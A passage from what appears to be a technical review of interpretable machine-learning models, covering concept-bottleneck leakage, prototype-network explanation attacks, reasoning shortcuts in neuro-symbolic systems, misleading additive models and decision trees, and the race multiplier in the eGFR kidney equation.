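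One remedy is to pass only yes-or-no values, called hard concepts, to the final step. This often reduces accuracy, although the loss was at most 1.3 percentage points in Park's four main comparisons. Another remedy is to train the final step on true concept values, so that it never learns to use any other information in the scores. Neither remedy ensures that the detector uses the right part of the image.

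### Two steps that collapse into one

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many recent designs automate it. A language model writes a list of concepts, and a vision-language model, which can compare images with text, scores how well each concept matches each image. The bottleneck model then learns to predict these scores and uses its predictions to choose a category. Researchers call such designs label-free.

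Tapli and colleagues identify a mathematical flaw in many concept bottleneck models. Let f(x) be the features that a pretrained network extracts from an image x. One matrix of weights, W_c, turns the features into concept scores, and a second, W_f, turns the concept scores into category scores. The output is W_f W_c f(x). Multiplying by these two matrices is the same as multiplying by the single matrix W = W_f W_c, so the whole calculation is one linear map from features to categories.

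The names then hardly matter, as a small example shows. Suppose an image has two features, a and b, and the best score for "cat" is a − b. If the concept layer computes "whiskers" as a + b and "tail" as a, the final step can double the tail score and subtract the whiskers score to get a − b. If the concepts are instead "edict", computed as 3a, and "statute", computed as b, the final step can divide the edict score by three and subtract the statute score to get the same result. In general, the final step can rebuild any linear classifier as long as the concept scores preserve all the information in the features. A long list of meaningless concepts can preserve that information just as well as a list of relevant ones.

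Tapli and colleagues found that concept bottleneck models stayed above 85% accurate at sorting photographs into 100 categories when their concepts were 2,500 random strings of letters. Models also passed 85% with words from a Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes". Replacing relevant concepts with random strings made almost no difference to accuracy.

They fix this by adding a simple nonlinear operation, which sets negative numbers to zero, inside the part of the network that computes the concepts. The two steps then no longer reduce to a single table of weights, and the choice of concepts affects accuracy. With random words in place of relevant concepts, accuracy on the same 100 categories fell by about 25 percentage points and varied more between training runs.

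The repair is only partial. The repaired model was about 85% accurate with relevant concepts and 25 points less accurate with random ones, which implies an accuracy of about 60%, while guessing would give 1%. This is probably because a vision-language model matches even a meaningless string slightly better with some images than with others, and thousands of these slight differences can identify a category. Relevant concepts therefore help, but most of the accuracy was available without them.

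The repair also made the model less accurate, so Tapli and colleagues trained its final step to imitate a classifier that uses the image features directly. This raised the model's accuracy from 82% to 85%, while the classifier it imitated reached 91%. They caution that models trained this way still need to be checked for leakage.

They also propose a check that builders can run before training, based on how evenly the vision-language model spreads its scores over a set of concepts. If the concepts are relevant, a few should match each image strongly. On the 100 categories, their measure of evenness was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings, out of a maximum of 4.61. The gap was much smaller for the bird concepts, which scored 4.31, compared with 4.49 for Roman law. The check can help builders choose concepts, but it can't show whether the finished model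 uses them.

### Side channels

A concept list rarely contains everything a model needs to answer accurately, so some builders add a side channel. This may be a set of extra unnamed numbers or a signal that selects which of several learned rules to apply. The side channel improves accuracy, but the model may then answer without using its concepts.

Debot and Marra measure this with the Sidechannel Independence Score, the share of predictions that stay the same when the side channel is switched off. They switch it off by replacing its output with something that does not depend on the image, such as the output's average over the training data.

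The score needs a baseline. Suppose a model labels 80% of faces "young", and labels every face "young" once the side channel is turned off. The model would score 80% even if its concepts had no effect.

Side channels can also compensate for a final step that is too simple. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present, a rule that logicians call exclusive or (XOR). No weighted sum of the two concepts can express this rule:

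| First concept | Second concept | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No |

Suppose the answer should be yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. If the final step adds a separate amount for each concept, the total is highest when both are present, and then the answer should be no. A side channel can solve this by supplying one number for "first but not second" and another for "second but not first", which the final step adds. Both numbers come entirely from the two concepts, yet a reader sees only a sum of unnamed numbers. Making the final step easier to read can therefore move the work of combining the concepts into a part of the model that nobody can read.

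Debot and Marra found this problem in models trained on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "beard" and "gray hair", and on MNIST-Addition, in which a model adds two handwritten digits. The CelebA concepts leave out information the task needs, whereas knowing the two digits is always enough to add them. Models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on their side channels on both tasks. Some did so on MNIST-Addition even though their final step was flexible enough to add the digits without a side channel.

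Debot and Marra then penalised models in training whenever switching off the side channel changed the prediction. On MNIST-Addition, the flexible models learned to add the digits accurately from the concepts alone. Models with a linear final step either relied on the side channel and were very accurate, or did not rely on it and were very inaccurate.

On CelebA, the penalty traded accuracy for independence, but the first gains in independence barely lowered accuracy. In one linear model, accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, while many of the largest weights for predicting "young" shifted from unnamed numbers to concepts such as "gray hair". Builders could apparently have had a much more readable model with almost the same accuracy, but training for accuracy alone gave them no reason to look for it.

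### Giving a model its own answers

Correcting a concept supplies the right value and also removes any extra information in the old one. Skirzyński and colleagues separated these effects by replacing models' concept scores with the same scores rounded to yes or no. A score of 0.7 for round heads, for example, became a yes. The model's stated answer stayed the same, so any drop in accuracy had to come from the replacement itself.

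They ran this test on the robots with several concept lists. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots whose concepts they replaced. The first two rows are for a standard model whose final step learned from true concept values, and the others are for a label-free model.

| Source of the concepts | Model's own answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
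| A list that people might make from examples | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| The same list, labelled by a vision-language model | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| A language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by a vision-language model | −5.2 | −5.2 |

The standard model's accuracy did not fall when it received its own answers and rose greatly when it received the true ones, as it should if the model uses its concepts. The label-free model lost accuracy with both sets of answers. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that it relied on leaked information that the replacement destroyed. Some of the loss may have another cause, since a correction in this design pushes the score close to the most extreme values seen in training. Even so, a final step that needs the exact score is not using the yes-or-no concept that a person reads.

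Correcting concepts also lowered accuracy on real images. On the skin lesions, correcting up to two concepts lowered a label-free model's accuracy from 70% to 60%. On the 25 bird species, a label-free model's accuracy fell from 85% to 45% when it received the true value of every concept. Before the corrections, it had been more than twice as accurate as the model with human labels. The bird result comes from a single training run, but a fall that large suggests much of the model's accuracy came from something other than the concepts as people understand them. Park saw a milder decline on small photographs of everyday objects and animals, where 50 corrections lowered a label-free model's accuracy from 87% to 78%.

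### What a good score can hide

Skirzyński and colleagues also measured leakage directly in four designs, using the robot concepts that people might list. In an energy-based model, leakage about the answer was only 0.002, compared with between 0.05 and 0.11 in the others, and leakage between concepts was zero. But until somebody corrects a concept, this model predicts the answer directly from its encoding of the image and doesn't use its concept values, so they didn't need to carry extra information.

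These leakage scores come from one training run, but the explanation follows from the design, and the model's response to corrections supports it. After a correction, the model switches to predicting from its concepts. Even when the model had the true rule's concepts and every correction was right, correcting at most one concept per robot lowered its accuracy from 87% to 85%. Accuracy rose, to 91%, only when people could correct every concept. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained the model on the list of concepts that people might write, but without requiring it to learn them, its accuracy rose by 8 percentage points, so it had been displaying concepts that it did not use and that made its answers worse.

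A concept can also carry information that the final step barely uses. Some robots in the test had types of feet that were missing from the training pictures and from the concept list. One design represents each concept with a string of numbers, and a separate classifier could tell from those numbers whether these feet were pointed or flat with 99% accuracy. The model itself made little use of this information. Measuring leakage in bits can therefore also overstate what influences the answer, because it measures what the concept values contain.

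Each of the other tests has its own blind spot:

| Result that looks good | Problem it can hide |
|---|---|
| The concepts are accurate | Their scores also carry information about the answer |
| Leakage is close to zero | The model predicts directly from the image |
| Switching off the side channel changes nothing | The concepts are random strings |
| Corrections improve the answer | The answer also depends heavily on a side channel |
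| Irrelevant concepts lower accuracy | Most of the accuracy remains without relevant concepts |

The same model can therefore score well on one measure and badly on another. A linear model built on random strings would pass Debot and Marra's test because it has no side channel. The energy-based model looks the most trustworthy of its group when judged by leakage alone. To interpret a low leakage score, an examiner first has to establish that the answer passes through the concepts at all, and then check what the concepts mean.

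### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that useful models often need some leakage, which most researchers treat as a defect to remove. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so the image X contains information about the answer Y beyond what the true concepts C provide (I(Y;X|C) > 0). A model that predicts from the concepts alone cannot use that information.

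Even after someone corrected every concept on the list, the standard model was right about only 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92% of the others. No correction could indicate that a foot was pointed, because the list had no concept for that type of foot.

The paper calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the model's extra values to contain all the information in the image that is relevant to the answer and missing from the concepts. *Localisation* requires the useful information about each concept to be in the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage both, the paper adds a training penalty for wrong answers the model gives when it receives the true value of every concept.

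The main demonstration uses the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck model, with its final step trained on the true concepts, was 48% accurate. A model with the same concepts, 500 unnamed values and the added penalty was 73% accurate. It predicted the concepts about as well as the strict model, and its accuracy also rose as people corrected those predictions. So leakage does not have to make a model less accurate or impossible to correct.

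The paper also questions whether such a model is any less interpretable. For each species, it compares the five largest weights in the two models' final steps. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, almost as many as between two training runs of the strict model. Without the penalty, only 2.0 matched. The paper argues that critics have not defined interpretability precisely enough for anyone to test their claim.

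This comparison shows that the leaky model uses the named concepts in a familiar way, but not how much the 500 unnamed values add. Many small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the unnamed values probably account for most of the 25-point gain in accuracy. Someone could test the model against Debot and Marra's definition of interpretability by switching off the unnamed values and counting how many answers change.

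The paper also says that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a strict model cannot fully explain its predictions. This confuses explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's choice. A strict model's concepts may not be enough to identify the species, but they account for the model's choice, right or wrong, because the final step receives nothing else. With the leaky model, a reader who knows every concept value and every weight on the concepts may still be unable to work out the prediction.

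A buyer could still reasonably prefer the model that is right 73% of the time, because partial explanations have some value and an opaque network has no named concepts to inspect or correct. But the seller could not honestly say that the model bases its predictions on its 22 concepts, and an examiner would have to test the rest of it like any opaque network. The paper acknowledges that leakage may help a model exploit misleading patterns in its training data and may make corrections unreliable when conditions change.

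### Corrections that make the answer worse

The penalty in that paper applies when someone has corrected every concept, but a busy radiologist might correct only one or two. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study such partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They call a set of corrections harmful if it increases the model's average error compared with making none.

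They prove that sufficiency and localisation do not prevent this. Even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, correcting concepts to their true values can still do arbitrarily large harm. Both conditions concern where the information is stored, but the harm depends on how the final step uses it. A correction changes the named concept and leaves the unnamed values alone, which can create a combination that the final step never learned to handle.

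For example, suppose a model tends to falsely detect bone spurs in blurred x-rays, and one of its unnamed values responds to blur by lowering the grade. The two errors cancel out. When a radiologist removes the false spur, the unnamed value still lowers the grade, so the new grade is too low.

Verghese and colleagues tested how common harmful corrections are on the bird photographs. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained models on each list plus extra unnamed values, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With no special training, correcting every concept increased the average error. With the penalty from the defence of leakage, it no longer did, but 91% of the orders still passed through at least one stage that was worse than making no corrections. Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that increased the error, lowered that share to 51%. Accuracy before any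 corrections stayed at about 78% throughout.

These percentages overstate the problem in this experiment, because even a tiny increase in error counts as harm. With only the first penalty, the average error at the worst stage rose by 0.0054, about a quarter of the 0.0198 increase that full correction caused in models without special training. The second penalty cut the rise to 0.0004. The corrections also came in random order, whereas a specialist would choose which concepts to check. But harm was greater when the concept list left out more of what mattered, which is also when builders have the strongest reason to allow leakage.

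Averages can also hide larger errors in individual cases. A radiologist who corrects a concept and sees the grade change learns that the concept affects the answer, but not whether the new grade is better. The screen shows the concepts but not the unnamed values that could make the grade worse. To find out how often corrections help, someone has to correct a few concepts at a time, as a radiologist would, on x-rays whose grades are already known.

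## Whether prototypes and logical symbols mean what they appear to mean

A radiologist can correct a bone spur score because people named that concept and labelled training images with it. Prototype networks and neural-symbolic hybrids usually have no such labels. A prototype network learns its own units during training and displays each one as a piece of a photograph. In a hybrid, people name the symbols when they write the rules, but the network has to learn which images each name applies to. Either kind of system can give right answers while the displayed picture or name misleads the user.

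### What counts as similar

ProtoPNet describes its prototypes and the regions of a new photograph as lists of numbers. If d is the distance between a prototype's list and a region's list, the similarity score is

s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε)),

where ε is a tiny number that keeps the score finite when the lists are identical. A distance of 10 gives a score of about 0.1, and a distance of 0.1 gives about 2.4. The network keeps each prototype's best score anywhere in the picture, multiplies it by a weight for each species, and picks the species with the highest total.

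The display puts the prototype next to the region that matched it. Nothing in the formula requires the two to match because of something visible, such as a red crest, although a reader will naturally assume that they do. Training rewards the network for placing patches from the same species close together and patches from different species far apart, and the network can use any regularity in the photographs to do this.

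Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that people can interpret ProtoPNet only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They found cases where the network scored patches as similar but a person would not, and cases of the reverse.

In the first experiment, they started with bird photographs in which the network had identified the species correctly and matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the picture. They then changed the colour values in small areas by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. In one example, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than before. It still named the right species, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

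In the second experiment, which involved no attack on the test images, Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources, and trained networks on the mixture. When they tested the networks on uncompressed photographs of those 100 species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same to people. Accuracy also fell, which suggests that the networks had used traces of the compression to recognise species. The display showed matching parts of birds but could not show those traces.

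Hoffmann and colleagues don't reject prototype networks. They found that training on altered images made the networks more robust, though less accurate. They worry most about medical images, where a mistaken match between two patches of tissue is much harder to spot than one between a stomach and a head.

The 2019 attack by Zheng and colleagues had already changed explanations without changing answers in PrototypeDL, which compares a whole handwritten digit with 15 prototypes. For one handwritten 2, the nearest prototype was another 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the nearest was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the network still answered 2. The attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range, far more than in the head-and-stomach experiment. Despite this vulnerability, PrototypeDL perfectly meets the formal stability requirement for self-explaining models,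 because the requirement covers only the weights and PrototypeDL's weights never vary.

### Recognising birds by car parts

Baniecki and Biecek changed the prototypes instead of the images. They used ProtoViT, a newer prototype network, with three underlying networks trained to identify 200 bird species. For each bird prototype, they searched photographs of cars for the patch whose internal description was closest to the prototype's and substituted it. They also retrained the final layer to correct for the small differences the substitutions introduced. In another version, they took the substitutes from photographs of 13 bird species the network had not learned to identify.

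| Underlying network | Accuracy with original prototypes | With parts of other bird species | With car parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

Only the smallest network, DeiT-Tiny, lost much accuracy. In one correct prediction, the most important evidence was the similarity between a bird's eye and a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4. One prototype that responded to black wings now showed a black car door.

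The network still uses its prototypes. The search selected car patches whose numbers were close to the original ones, so the calculation changed little. When Baniecki and Biecek trained the networks with car prototypes without this search, accuracy was only 69% to 77%. The network's answer therefore depends heavily on the numbers, but the picture that illustrates them can change from a wing to a car door with little effect.

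A different kind of test supports this reading. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), replacing a trained network's prototypes with random numbers cut its accuracy on birds from 92.0% to 1.5%. This shows that the network uses its prototypes, but it doesn't show what they mean, because scrambling an essential layer of almost any trained network would ruin its accuracy.

A reader would probably notice car parts in a bird classifier, but parts of the wrong birds worked about as well and would be much harder to notice. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people may miss such substitutions when they see only small patches. The manipulation requires full access to the model, so a developer who wanted a more convincing display could carry it out, but an outside user could not.

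Baniecki and Biecek also found that an attacker can make a prototype network for medical images change its diagnosis in response to a hidden trigger while the displayed explanation conceals the trigger.

Baniecki and Biecek suggest using concept bottleneck models where security matters. When people have labelled the concepts, training has no step at which an attacker could swap one illustration for another, and a reader can compare a name such as "red wing" with the picture. They infer this from the design. They did not attack any concept bottleneck models and knew of no hidden-trigger attacks on them. They expect attackers to need more sophisticated methods, such as interfering with the automatic generation of concepts. Labels also do not prevent leakage.

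### Matches left off the screen

Even if every displayed match were meaningful, the display might leave out what decided the answer. A ProtoPNet for 200 bird species has about 2,000 prototypes, and the usual display shows the ten with the highest scores. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an invented network that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins.

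| Prototype | Score in picture A | Score in picture B | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crests | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Pictures A and B both score 115 for royal, but A scores 47 for emperor and B scores 137, so the network classifies A as royal and B as emperor. If the display shows only the strongest match, it shows the same royal beak with the same score of 8 for both pictures, even though that match is evidence against classifying B as emperor.

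Soria and colleagues then calculated how many of the top matches a reader would need to be certain of a real network's answer. The average was 239 for birds, 78 for pets and 25 for cars. It was below ten only for handwritten digits. Wrong predictions required more matches than right ones (352 against 217 for birds), so a long list could at least warn the reader that a prediction may be wrong.

Certainty is a demanding standard because the answer must stay the same for every combination of hidden scores that the displayed ones leave open, including combinations that no photograph would produce. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, used a looser test. They removed all but the top-scoring prototypes and checked whether the network still gave the same answer. ProtoPNet usually did, even with relatively few prototypes.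 ProtoPool, a later design that shares prototypes between species, kept only 12% of its answers with ten prototypes, and 39% with 100 of its 202. So the usual display is a fair summary of some designs and a very poor one of others, though the displays look much alike.

### Whether people can tell right from wrong

Prototypes might still be useful if they helped people notice when a network is wrong. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE*, with 50 online participants for each combination of method and task. In one task, participants saw a bird photograph, a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

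Kim and colleagues compared two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with two methods that highlight important regions of the image. ProtoPNet adds up its matches, while ProtoTree uses its matches as the branching points of a decision tree.

| Method | Kind | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Prototypes, by design | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
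| ProtoTree | Prototypes, by design | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | Highlighted regions, by design | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Grad-CAM | Highlighted regions, post-hoc | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet did slightly better than the others, but its result was no better than chance. Participants believed ProtoTree's wrong predictions almost as often as its right ones, so its explanations barely helped them distinguish the two.

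The last column covers only photographs the network classified correctly. On photographs it classified wrongly, participants' success rate fell to 32% with BagNet and 26% with Grad-CAM, where guessing would give 25%. Kim and colleagues did not run this version with the prototype networks. They also had no group without explanations, because participants who saw neither explanations nor species names would have had no basis for an answer. The study therefore shows that people could not reliably use the prototypes to catch errors, but it does not show that the prototypes made them more gullible.

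Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the region it had matched. Their ratings barely correlated with ProtoTree's own scores (0.06) and had no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's. They still valued the explanations, although these had done little to help them find errors. After learning how well they had done, participants across the whole study said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2% more accurate before they would prefer it for a low-risk task, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one.

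Davoodi and colleagues criticise HIVE for testing prototypes on a single set of images, asking for fine-grained ratings that people may interpret differently, hiding the networks' scores, and drawing rectangles that could include more of the picture than the network had matched. They ran a larger study of six prototype designs on birds, cars and animals, with simpler questions and more exact outlines. Participants compared two examples at a time and could accept one, both or neither.

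| Design | Prototypes accepted as a clear, relevant part | Matches accepted as similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% |

The better method confirmed the mismatch that HIVE had found. For every design, people rejected most of the matches. The mismatch was clearest with ProtoTree, where people understood nine in ten prototypes but accepted only about a third of the matches. Someone who saw only the prototypes would get a much better impression of the network than someone who also saw how it used them.

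More recent results are mixed. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), participants judged 92% of bird prototypes, 86% of car prototypes and 71% of pet prototypes to be inconsistent. When the researchers split such prototypes, participants rated at least 80% of the results in each set as more consistent. *Tell me why* (2025) describes a newer design with some prototypes that are easy to name. All 50 sampled pictures for one prototype showed a bird's breast, and 82% of those for another showed people. A third prototype responded to text in the photographs, such as signatures, which may be a bias in the data. As with the asthma rule, looking at the parts revealed something an accuracy score would not have shown.

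But clearer prototypes do not necessarily help people catch errors. *EPIC* (2025) tests a post-hoc method that uses prototypes. Participants could recognise correct predictions from its explanations but had trouble identifying wrong ones, much as in HIVE.

### Right sums from misread digits

Unlike unnamed pictures, the symbols in a neural-symbolic hybrid have names, and people write the rules that connect them. The system can still attach the wrong meanings to the symbols while obeying the rules and giving accurate answers, a failure called a reasoning shortcut. Obeying the rules therefore does not necessarily make the learned symbols easier to understand, although *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) notes a common belief that it does.

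Marconato and colleagues show this with the system that adds two handwritten digits, which builders train on sums alone. Suppose there are only two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and the network learns these readings:

| Handwritten digit | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's reading | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The network reads the first pair as 3 and 6, which add up to 9, and the second as 1 and 4, which add up to 5. Both answers follow the rule and are correct, but the network has misread every digit. The error shows up in the answer only with a new combination. Given a handwritten 2 and 4, the network reads 4 and 3 and answers 7 instead of 6.

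This is one of many such solutions. Ten pairs of readings add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 sets of readings fit the training data perfectly if the network always reads a given digit the same way. Only one of them is correct, and training does not favor it because all 60 get every training sum right. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) makes the general point that a shortcut already scores as well as possible on the training objective, so standard training gives the network no way to escape it.

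Shortcuts also cause failures in practice. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes a system that learned wrong meanings for the digits 0, 1 and 2 but still added them correctly. These meanings failed when the task involved other digits, or multiplying the same digits instead of adding them.

### When shortcuts arise

According to Marconato and colleagues, shortcuts are possible when both the rules allow wrong symbols to produce the right answer and the network is flexible enough to learn those symbols. Correct rules and clean data do not prevent shortcuts.

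More data would solve the digit problem, as long as the network reads each image separately. But in some tasks, even a complete set of examples is not enough. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its network swaps the two symbols, the car will still stop and go correctly in every possible scene, because the rule treats them identically. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries in the rules and treats the search for shortcuts as a problem of assigning values under constraints. Builders can therefore look for some of these risks before training, much as one can count the 60 readings above by hand.

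The car still makes the right decisions with the swapped symbols as long as the rule stays the same. Marconato and colleagues accept that shortcuts don't matter to someone who needs only accurate answers that comply with the rules. But shortcuts cause errors when anyone relies on the symbols themselves. If a passenger asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian, the explanation will mention a red light that is not there. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

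Formal verification does not solve the problem either. Engineers might prove that a car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is active. The proof can be valid and still give no assurance that the car will stop for real pedestrians, because the network decides when the symbol is active.

Nobody seems to know how common shortcuts are in deployed systems, and Marconato and colleagues say this is difficult to gauge. They cite nine papers from 2018 to 2024 in which systems trained in standard ways learned shortcuts, and conclude that shortcuts occur naturally in the field's benchmarks. They do not estimate what share of systems or tasks is affected. Such an estimate would be hard to produce because accuracy figures cannot reveal a shortcut. Detecting one requires comparing the network's readings with the true symbols for a set of images, and builders usually lack those labels.

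### What removes them

Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy. In the digit example, labelling one 2 and one 4 would settle all four readings, because the two sums then determine the 3 and the 5. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* proposes using a single labelled image of each digit as an anchor. The network's readings must then fit both the sum and the anchors.

This takes far less work than labelling every image, but it relies on the network correctly matching new images to the anchors they resemble. That is easy for handwritten digits. With pedestrians at night or patches of tissue, the network might match images by lighting or compression, as ProtoPNet did with birds.

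Extra examples can also help if they rule out wrong readings. Adding 2 + 2 = 4 to the training data fixes the readings of 2 and 3, which cuts the possible sets of readings from 60 to ten. Adding 2 + 4 = 6 then leaves only the correct set. Thousands more images of 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 would rule out none of the 60, so the variety of the examples matters more than their number.

Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same symbols. If the digit network also had to give the product of each original pair, only four sets of readings would remain: the correct one and three in which the network swaps 4 and 5, 2 and 3, or both pairs. The swaps would remain because order does not affect a sum or a product.

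Builders can also change the rules to treat the symbols differently. Suppose the car's training includes emergencies in which it must stop for pedestrians but not for red lights. The table compares three ways the network might use its symbols.

| What the network has learned | Ordinary driving | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct symbols | Always right | Always right |
| "Pedestrian" and "red light" swapped | Always right | Wrong when only one of them is present |
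| Correct "pedestrian", but "red light" also responds to pedestrians | Always right | Always right |

The new rule eliminates the swap but not the last shortcut. With a pedestrian in the road, the car must stop in both situations, so a false red light never changes the car's decision. A builder who saw the network pass both tests could easily conclude that the symbols were correct. Ruling out the remaining error would require training on a task in which a false red light leads to a wrong answer even when a pedestrian is present.

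The network's design matters too. If it processes both digits together, it may assign each digit to the other's symbol, and the error won't show up in any sum. Processing each image separately prevents this, but only because the builders already know which image belongs to which symbol.

Marconato and colleagues review about ten such remedies and consider it an open problem to find an effective one that needs little labelling. They also describe ways to make a system indicate uncertainty about its symbols, for example by training several networks. If five networks give the same sums but read the digits differently, the sums do not determine the readings. If the networks agree on the digits, that is weaker evidence that the sums do determine them, because all five might have learned the same shortcut.

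Prototype networks and hybrids can both give correct answers when what they display doesn't mean what it appears to mean. The bird classifier names species correctly with a headlight in place of an eye, and the digit network adds correctly while misreading every digit. Testing more answers of the same kind may not reveal either fault. An examiner has to test the displayed unit separately, by collecting new images in which people have marked the true part or symbol and counting how often the unit responds only to it.

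## Failures of readable rules and scores in public use

Rule lists, scorecards and simple formulas largely avoid the problem of explanations that don't match how a system reaches its answers. Their answers come from the rule that people read, as long as the software applies it correctly. But people may not examine the rule closely enough to find its faults. Several public agencies and health systems used such rules for years before correcting or dropping them, and the records show who could read each rule, who did, and what forced the change.

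### What a complete reading can miss

Someone who reads every curve of an additive model can still draw the wrong conclusion. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained additive models on the same data with different algorithms. On records of defendants in Broward County, three models had similar accuracy but contradictory curves. Race had no effect on the risk of reoffending in one model and a strong effect in another. The models also disagreed about whether length of stay made no difference or risk rose steeply with it.

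Suppose, for example, that nearly everyone in the north of a town belongs to group A and nearly everyone in the south to group B. One model adds two points of risk for belonging to group B, and the other adds two points for living in the south.

| Person | Model that uses group | Model that uses district |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, north (common) | 0 | 0 |
| Group B, south (common) | 2 | 2 |
| Group A, south (rare) | 0 | 2 |
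| Group B, north (rare) | 2 | 0 |

The models disagree only about the rare cases, so they are almost equally accurate. The second model doesn't mention group, so a reader may conclude that it treats both groups alike, although almost everyone in group B gets two extra points.

Chang and colleagues found that models using fewer inputs are more likely to hide bias in this way. They compared two versions of one method, one that spreads its predictions over many inputs and a sparse one that concentrates on a few. The sparse version showed little or no effect of race or sex on reoffending. Its prediction error was 0.5% higher than the other version's overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, though there were only 31 of them, so the second figure could easily be chance. On census data about income, the sparse version's error was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race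 was recorded as "other".

These results suggest that a shorter model is not always easier to check, since it may not mention race at all, as with the three-rule list for Broward County.

The fitting method also affects which faults a reader can see. In a set of intensive-care records, many healthier patients lacked a measurement of how well their lungs took up oxygen, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. Two kinds of additive model showed a sudden drop in the risk of death at exactly 332, which would make an attentive reader suspicious. A third kind, which fits only smooth curves, could not show the drop and instead bent the curve between 300 and 600, underestimating the risk for patients in that range.

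Decision trees can also mislead readers when a path includes conditions that have no bearing on the answer. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, give a textbook example that sorts drawings into crosses and circles. The tree first checks whether y is above 0.73 and, if not, whether x is above 0.64. A yes to either question leads to the same shape, and two noes lead to the other. One of the tree's three paths therefore reads "y is at most 0.73 and x is above 0.64", but the condition on y is unnecessary because any drawing with x above 0.64 gets the same answer. They found the same flaw in trees from a number of other books and surveys.

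Readers can misread the Broward County list too. Someone with five prior offences gets a "yes" from the third rule, after failing to match the first two. Because those two rules also predict "yes", anyone with more than three prior offences gets that answer, whatever their age or sex. A reader might still think that the person's age and sex mattered, since the first two rules mention them.

An idle condition does not make a prediction wrong, but it does harm when people act on it. A refused applicant, for example, might spend months changing something that had no effect on the refusal. Idle conditions are easy to detect. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) separates the paths that lead to the given answer from those that lead to a different one. A condition is idle if the rest of its path still rules out every path to a different answer.

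### A multiplier for race in kidney tests

Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product. The estimate, known as eGFR, falls as the kidneys fail. *Determination of the best method to estimate glomerular filtration rate* reproduces the equation that many laboratories adopted after 2009:

eGFR = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

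Here S is the creatinine level, and κ and α are constants that differ between men and women. A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.69 milligrams per decilitre gets an estimate of 18.0. If his record describes him as Black, the same blood sample gives 20.9.

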